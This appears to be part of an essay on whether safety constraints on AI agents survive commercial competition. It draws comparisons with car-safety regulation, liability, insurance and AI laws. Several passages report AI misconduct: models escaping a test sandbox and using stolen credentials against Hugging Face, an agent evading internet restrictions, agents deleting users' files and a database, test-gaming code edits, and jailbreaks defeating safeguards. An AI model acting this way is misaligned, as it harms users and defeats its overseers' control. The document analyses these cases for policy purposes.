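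### School buses in Austin

During the same months, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a case in Atlanta. By 1 December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 violations since the start of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

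Waymo attributed the violations to a software fault that made cars slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. Such a fault could arise without any decision to drive more assertively. The only evidence that the assertive driving caused the violations is that the two happened at about the same time.

On 20 November, the district asked Waymo to keep its cars out of the area while children were getting on and off buses, until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. The district says Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo said its recent software fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service. Waymo did announce a voluntary recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB.

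The district's proposal would have worked like a simple shield, preventing every violation during those hours but also blocking many harmless trips. Waymo chose a targeted fix that, if it worked, should have barely reduced performance. But the violations continued. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry on 9 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Its documented reason for refusing the time limit was confidence in its software, and nothing in these accounts shows that a competitor influenced the decision.

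In one case, a person overrode a car's correct decision to stop. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) notes that six vehicles passed the bus during that stop. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) adds that other vehicles had passed before the car requested help. Human approval adds safety only if the person has enough information and attention to refuse when necessary.

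### Company promises that depend on rivals

AI companies have been more explicit about competition when writing rules for themselves. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

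Competition is therefore part of the documented reason, and Anthropic made the decision itself. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint lowers the risk much less than a common rule does, which gives Anthropic's argument some support. But that restraint still lowers the risk, so the model doesn't support the stronger claim that pausing alone achieves nothing. The new policy replaces the pledge with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. It doesn't address whether Anthropic would weaken a guardrail on an agent it already sells.

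OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework comes closer to the argument about agents because it covers safeguards on models OpenAI releases. It says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

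The clause shows that OpenAI foresaw the pressure described in the previous section and wanted room to respond to it, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has weakened any safeguard for this reason. The clause might even help keep constraints in place. Its public warning that OpenAI would follow suit could deter a rival from dropping its own constraints, if the rival expects to lose when OpenAI does the same. It wouldn't deter a rival that already sells an unconstrained system.

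### Safeguards and delays in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have also kept some constraints that make their products less useful to certain customers. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. This constraint on the agent itself makes it less useful for some legitimate work, because a security engineer testing a company's own network may need the same help as an attacker. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it planned to offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through a separate programme called Daybreak.

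Anthropic sells one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Its June 2026 system card for the previous versions describes the concern that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Selling a second, less restricted version to customers it trusts lets a developer reduce over-blocking for them while keeping the constraint for everyone else. It also makes the constraint easier to keep under competition, since the customers who would lose most from it can use the less restricted version instead of switching supplier. The arrangement still depends on how well the developer checks its customers. A developer under pressure to sell more could loosen the constraint by admitting more people to the less restricted version, without changing the safeguards on either one.

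In 2026, OpenAI restrained its own conduct by pausing some training. In July, two of its models broke out of the closed environment where it was testing their hacking skills and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Nolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

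A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past restrictions on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

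Both pauses came after OpenAI's agents had got past its controls, and by then at least the Hugging Face attack was public. The pauses can't show what OpenAI would have done about the same weaknesses if nobody outside the company had known of them. Uber likewise restored all three protections only after a death that led to a federal investigation. An incident makes the expected harm of a loose constraint much clearer to the developer, and it can bring regulators, customers and journalists into a decision the developer previously made alone.

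The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that a developer will accept a commercial loss. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI held the model back because of these results, and it earns nothing from the public while it is shelved.

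However, safety and commercial interest may have favored the same decision here. A company that asks an agent to tidy one folder doesn't want it to change others, so an agent that exceeds its instructions is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. The earlier incidents would also have made another failure especially damaging. The case shows that competition didn't force OpenAI to release the model on schedule, but not how OpenAI would treat a model that satisfied its customers and endangered only outsiders.

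### Users who remove restrictions

A developer may keep a constraint in place by default but let its customers loosen it. Nolan reports a case from July 2026 in which Matt Shumer, an investor, was running an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safety restrictions than normal. The agent worked alone for more than an hour and deleted almost all the files on his Mac before he stopped it.

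The lighter restrictions probably made this easier, but they may not have been the main cause. Several other developers complained that the same model deleted files without being told to, and one of them, Bruno Lemos, said it had wiped his company's live database. Nolan doesn't say that Lemos had reduced any restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and said it was working on a fix. The incident with lighter restrictions is also a single anecdote, and it doesn't show how many people run agents this way without trouble.

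Shumer chose the settings himself, and the article doesn't give his reason or suggest that competition played a part. One likely motive for users in general is avoiding delay. Companies advertise agents that can write code or clear a backlog overnight, but an agent that stops at midnight to ask permission may do nothing until morning. Approvals slow down even short tasks. The coding run that Dai and Wang timed would take more than twice as long if a user spent five seconds (an invented figure) approving each tool call.

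Frequent requests can also make approval less useful. If 1 tool call in 200 is harmful, a user who judges every request correctly approves 99.5 per cent of them, almost as many as a user who approves everything without looking. The approval rate is therefore a poor measure of how well people check requests. A better measure is how many of the harmful calls they catch, and someone who has just approved 199 harmless calls may not look closely at the next.

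Shumer's case also differs from the earlier argument, which assumes that a developer loosens a constraint partly because other people bear the harm. Shumer lost his own files. People who bear all the harm from an accident may still remove a constraint if they underestimate how likely the accident is, or if the constraint interrupts them every few minutes while the accident has never happened to them. A developer that lets users remove the constraint can sell a cautious agent by default, compete for users who want a faster one, and leave those users with the decision and much of the damage.

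## What would make a constraint commercially stable

A developer has a commercial reason to keep a constraint when the extra revenue from dropping it would be less than the developer's own losses from the added harm. Better engineering, informed buyers, liability, separate versions for vetted customers and binding rules can all help meet this condition. Each has gaps, and the AI laws passed so far mostly regulate developers' documents and procedures rather than the constraints inside their agents.

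### The condition in numbers

Let R be the yearly revenue a developer would gain by dropping a constraint, H the expected harm this would add, and f the fraction of that harm the developer would pay for. The developer keeps the constraint if

R < f × H

The two developers sharing a $100 million market both dropped their constraints because doing so gained each of them $12.2 million (R) and cost $6 million (f × H, or 30 per cent of $20 million). Either of two changes would reverse this. If the constraint lowered performance by 2 points instead of 5, dropping it would gain $5.0 million and still cost $6 million. If the gap stayed at 5 points but the developer bore 70 per cent of the harm, dropping the constraint would gain $12.2 million and cost $14 million. In both cases the constraint is commercially stable, because the developer does better by keeping it whatever its rival does.

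Smaller changes can work together. The table shows how much of the $20 million in harm a developer must bear before it prefers to keep the constraint.

| Performance gap | Revenue gained by dropping the constraint | Share of the harm the developer must bear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | $12.2 million | 61% |
| 4 points | $9.9 million | 49% |
| 3 points | $7.4 million | 37% |
| 2 points | $5.0 million | 25% |
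| 1 point | $2.5 million | 12% |

Running costs make the condition harder to meet. If the constraint also costs $2 million a year in computing and staff time, dropping it at a gap of 2 points gains $7 million in total, more than the $6 million lost by dropping it.

The developer also acts on its own estimate of H, which may be far too low. Uber had not adequately assessed the risks of its road tests, so even full liability might not have changed its decisions before the crash in Tempe.

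### Constraints that reduce performance less

Much of the measured performance loss comes from poor training and from blocking safe actions, and engineers can reduce both. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave (2025) of the research non-profit FAR.AI thinks safety researchers should aim for methods that developers would adopt without being told to. He compares such methods to training language models on human preferences. No law requires that training, but a developer that skipped it would fall behind. He argues that such methods matter more as the number of developers near the frontier grows, because safety then depends on companies in several countries that no single law covers.

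This approach needs no agreement between rivals, but it can't remove the unavoidable loss. The depot robot lost 30 points, of which 8 were unavoidable. If the same market formula applied to its score, perfect engineering would reduce the extra revenue gained by dropping the constraint to $19.0 million, down from $45.3 million. If dropping it added $20 million of harm, the developer would still have to bear 95 per cent of that harm before keeping the constraint became profitable. Engineering alone is therefore enough only when a safe agent can do nearly everything an unsafe one can.

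### Buyers who value reliability

Some safety failures also annoy customers, which gives developers a commercial reason to fix them. Gleave reports that AI companies have worked hard to stop coding agents from altering code so that it appears to pass its tests, because this behaviour makes the agents less useful. His own engineers still often see it. He also says that OpenAI withdrew a version of a model after its excessive flattery of users caused widespread complaints.

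Gleave believes many people would accept a slightly less capable model if it didn't lie about finishing a task, but he says buyers can't compare models on this. The first claim is his impression, not a survey result. The second is easier to support. A company that tries an agent on 500 tasks will learn roughly what share it completes. But if the agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, the trial has only a 5 per cent chance of revealing it.

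Suppose buyers who understand the constraint consider the added reliability worth 4 points of performance. The 5-point gap then shrinks to 1 point for them and stays at 5 for everyone else. The developer would gain $2.5 million by dropping the constraint if all buyers understood it and $12.2 million if none did. If the developer bears $6 million of the harm, about 64 per cent of the market would have to understand the constraint for keeping it to be more profitable than dropping it.

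Public ratings are one way to inform buyers, and the US car market shows how much they can achieve. The regulator, NHTSA, tests new cars and publishes the results. In model year 2018 it added automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, about 65 per cent of new vehicles in model year 2022 met its test for braking behind another vehicle. Electronic stability control and rear visibility technology had each reached only about 70 per cent of vehicles while they depended on the same programme.

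NHTSA doubted that ratings would work as well for braking that protects pedestrians, because the people it protects are not in the car. The same applies to AI agents. A buyer may pay for an agent that doesn't delete the buyer's own files, but has less reason to pay for one that avoids harming strangers.

Someone also has to keep ratings up to date. NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian braking and other features to its ratings for model year 2026. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that NHTSA postponed this by a year after an industry group complained that the agency had not published its pedestrian test procedures.

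### Liability and insurance

Liability raises f, the fraction of harm that the developer pays for. If courts made the developer compensate everyone its agent injured, f would approach 100 per cent, and even the 5-point constraint would be worth keeping.

In practice a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose dropping a constraint creates a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that does $2 billion of damage. The expected harm is $20 million, as before, but a developer worth $100 million can lose no more than that. Its expected loss is 1 per cent of $100 million, or $1 million, so f is only 5 per cent even if the law makes it liable for all the damage. Liability therefore does less to restrain a small company when the possible damage far exceeds what the company is worth.

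Compulsory insurance could close this gap, because an insurer that covered the full $2 billion would have to charge at least $20 million a year for the extra risk. This works only if the insurer charges less when the constraint is in place. If the premium is the same either way, insurance weakens the incentive to keep the constraint, since the developer can drop it and leave the insurer to pay.

Insurers need records of past losses to set such prices. When car makers agreed in 2016 to install emergency braking, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, quoted the chief executive of an insurance company on discounts (IIHS 2016). He said that wide use would let insurers measure the technology's effect on claims, so that more of them could consider discounts. These discounts were to come after the technology had spread, so they could not have been the main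 reason for its early adoption.

Insurers have far less experience with AI agents, and some have chosen to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion leaves the loss with the company that uses or sells the agent. This raises f if that company can pay, but it doesn't reward any particular constraint. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, ties insurance to tests of the agent against its own standard. That comes closer to a premium that depends on the constraint, provided the tests predict real losses.

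Gan's model of competing laboratories suggests that making developers pay for harm could reduce risk more when the danger is moderate, though the model concerns speed rather than constraints on agents. It attributes the extra risk to competition for the prize and to each laboratory's failure to count the danger to its rivals. That failure accounts for 56 per cent of the extra risk when racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, but competition for the prize accounts for more when the chance is 75 per cent.

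New state laws on AI safety do little to increase liability. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), passed in 2026, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the act expressly gives individuals no right to sue under it. People harmed by an agent would have to rely on other law, such as negligence, where they would need to show that the developer had been careless.

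### Separate limits for vetted users

A constraint often reduces performance much more for a few customers than for the rest. Suppose it lowers performance by 1 point for 80 per cent of the $100 million market and by 20 points for the other 20 per cent, perhaps security engineers. Dropping the constraint for everyone gains the developer $2.0 million from the first group and $7.6 million from the second. This $9.6 million exceeds the $6 million in harm that the developer would pay for, so the developer drops the constraint.

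If the developer sells the engineers a less restricted version, as Anthropic does with Mythos, it already has the $7.6 million, and dropping the constraint for the remaining customers would gain it only $2.0 million more. If those customers account for four-fifths of the added harm, the developer would pay $4.8 million for that harm, so it keeps their constraint. The less restricted version still adds as much as $4 million of harm, or less if vetting keeps out dangerous customers.

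The federal rule on emergency braking in cars similarly relaxes a constraint for specific uses without giving every driver an off switch. NHTSA prohibits manufacturers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to switch emergency braking off, with an exception for law enforcement. It also allows emergency braking to switch off as a side effect of another setting, such as a trailer-towing mode in which the manufacturer has found that the system can't work safely.

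For AI agents, the arrangement fails if ordinary users can get around their stricter limits. Gleave says that within one or two weeks of testing, his organisation found prompts that defeated the safeguards of both Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 every time. Developers have changed their safeguards since those 2025 models, so the result doesn't show how well current limits hold. Gleave also notes that developers aimed the 2025 safeguards narrowly at the most dangerous subjects, which probably helped commercially because most customers would never encounter them.

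### A pledge and a rule on emergency braking

Car makers have had both a voluntary agreement and a binding rule on emergency braking. In March 2016, twenty manufacturers with more than 99 per cent of the US market promised to make it standard on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022. NHTSA estimated that the agreement would achieve this three years sooner than regulation would.

The required performance was modest. In tests at 12 and 25 mph, the system had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one test or by 5 mph in both. The manufacturers reported their progress every year, and Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, helped monitor it.

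By 2020, ten manufacturers had reached the target of 95 per cent of vehicles, but IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reports that five had equipped less than half. All 20 had reached it by the end of the production year that began in September 2022. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) shows that some manufacturers reached it only in that last year: General Motors went from 73 to 98 per cent, Jaguar Land Rover from 75 to 99, Maserati from 71 to 96 and Porsche from 70 to 96.

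Several features probably helped the pledge succeed. Almost every competitor had signed, so none could expect to gain much by leaving the system out. The target was measurable, the results were public and the technology was cheap enough to become standard. Manufacturers also knew that NHTSA was still working on regulation. The pledge did not cause the whole increase, because some manufacturers would have installed the brakes anyway. Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla had already met the target by 2019.

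One of the pledge's two gaps concerned heavier vehicles, which had a later deadline. Because the target was an average, General Motors could reach 95 per cent across its whole range by 2023 with the system in only 6 per cent of its vehicles weighing between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds.

The other gap was speed. NHTSA found that the vast majority of deaths, injuries and damage occurred above 25 mph, outside the pledge's range. In 2024 it therefore issued a binding rule requiring new light vehicles to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. It valued the benefits at $6.2 to $7.6 billion and the costs at $354 million.

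Even with such a ratio, manufacturers may not meet the standard without a rule, because they pay the $354 million and recover it only if buyers will pay more for the car. Some of the benefit goes to pedestrians, who pay the manufacturer nothing.

The rule has not yet taken effect. The industry's main association asked a federal court to review it in January 2025, and National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the court put the case on hold the following month. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* quotes the agency's head as saying that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. That headline presents the delay as final, but it is still only a proposal.

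The two sides disagree about whether carmakers can meet the standard. In 2024, NHTSA expected that most vehicles would need only better software and that 5 per cent would also need radar as a second sensor. The industry association argues that avoiding a collision at 62 mph is unrealistic and that cars built to the standard would brake erratically, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. NHTSA's newer tests of 2025 models give the industry's argument some support, because the systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates still call the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

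The voluntary pledge therefore secured a constraint that cost manufacturers little, while the more demanding constraint still depends on a rule the industry is contesting. A similar pledge among AI developers might preserve simple checks on tool calls, but this history gives less reason to expect it to preserve constraints that noticeably reduce performance.

### What AI laws and agreements check

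The braking rule tests the constraint itself, by driving a car at an obstacle. Most rules for AI developers work less directly.

Illinois SB 315 goes furthest among US state laws. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and they must comply with it (DLA Piper, 2026). From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers compliance with the Act and the developer's internal controls for achieving it (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

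An auditor would therefore examine a guardrail only if it formed part of those duties, for example because the developer's framework promised it. Since the law concerns catastrophic risk, the duties would probably include a safeguard against helping someone make a biological weapon, but not a check that stops an agent from cancelling the wrong airline ticket.

The Act may still discourage developers from loosening the constraints it covers. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Rivals could then see that a promised safeguard was gone and respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint between competitors requires this. Employees could also report a hidden change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a required anonymous reporting process with monthly updates to the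 employee who raised the concern. California and New York have similar transparency laws but don't require independent audits.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 took other approaches. An early version of SB 813 would have had state-approved private bodies certify AI systems and given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. This defence lowers f, so it would make constraints more stable only if a developer that lost a constraint also lost its certificate. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, which could improve audits but wouldn't itself require developers to keep any constraint.

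Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties that the European Union's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models. It can request documents, evaluate models itself, and ask a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers apply to the model, and many constraints on agents are in separate code that another company may have written.

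The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 has no such powers behind it. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results.

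| Measure | Binding | What somebody checks | Whether it reaches the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car makers' pledge, 2016 | No | Braking in low-speed tests | Yes |
| Federal braking rule, 2024 | Yes, once the deadline arrives | Braking at higher speeds and in darkness | Yes, and it prohibits a simple off switch |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Documents, and the model if the Commission evaluates it | Partly, if the constraint is in the model |
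| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, with audits from 2028 | Compliance with the Act and internal controls | Only if the developer's duties include it |
| White House accord, 2026 | No | Each company's own controls | Only if those controls include it |

Like the car makers' pledge, the accord is voluntary, but it lacks the features that probably made the pledge work. The car makers agreed on a performance test and a deadline, published their progress and included nearly the whole market. Outsiders could see that Porsche was at 70 per cent, whereas one of the six AI companies could loosen a guardrail without anyone outside the group finding out.

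The signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and could use those meetings to agree on tests for agents. Gan notes that meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns, and distinguishes agreements on safety standards from agreements on prices or output. A shared test for harmful tool calls would probably be easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement on which customers to sell to.

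### Bad constraints, foreign rivals and paper compliance

A binding rule can keep a bad constraint in place as well as a good one. Since 1995, a federal standard has required a foot pedal for a car's main brakes, although a fully driverless car has nobody to press it. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a proposal to let such cars use electronic commands instead while keeping the same limits on stopping distance. Those limits still suit driverless cars because they specify a result instead of a design. A law that required every agent to have a judge model could likewise have forced developers to keep SafePred, which lost more harmless tasks than rival guardrails and prevented less harm than most of them.

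Regulators are also slow to correct mistakes. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* cites a congressional report that found that by 2022 NHTSA had issued only six of the 22 rules Congress ordered between 2012 and 2015, and all six were late. Land Line, which truckers read, argues that delay can be useful, citing a driver whose truck jackknifed on a snowy Michigan road when its emergency brakes activated for no reason. The braking rule for cars tries to prevent this by including tests for false activation. A rule for agents could do the same by limiting how many harmless tasks are blocked as well as how many harmful ones are allowed.

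Jensen and colleagues also point out that a country may regulate too little in order to outcompete others. The braking rule avoids part of this problem because it applies to every new light vehicle sold in the United States, so Toyota and BMW have to meet it just as Ford does. A rule that covered every agent sold in a country would also treat foreign and domestic sellers alike, but it would be harder to enforce against a model that anyone can download. Gleave warns that for many risks, the world's safety depends on the least safe model, because criminals will choose that one.

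A commercially stable constraint would survive a foreign rival that had none. In the version with a 2-point gap, if the rival drops its constraint, a developer earns $45.0 million by keeping its own and $44 million by dropping it. A developer that keeps its constraint still loses $5.0 million to the rival, and may ask its government to relax the rules for that reason. Gan's finding that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule also applies here, because the developer can protect people from its own agent but not from its rival's.

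Audits may also reward good paperwork, since a company with a vague framework can easily pass if the auditor checks only whether it follows that framework. Illinois's requirements on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest help against careless or biased auditors, but they don't strengthen a company's commitments. General Motors' heavier vehicles show that a company can also meet a precise target without addressing the cases the target doesn't cover.

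An audit of the agent itself would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. The auditor could test the version that customers use, with its actual settings, on harmful and harmless tasks, both with and without the constraint. Repeating the test unannounced would reveal whether the developer had raised a threshold since the last visit. The auditor would have to keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly, or developers could train their agents to pass. These tests would take more time and computing power than reading a framework, and they would still miss harms that nobody had thought to include.
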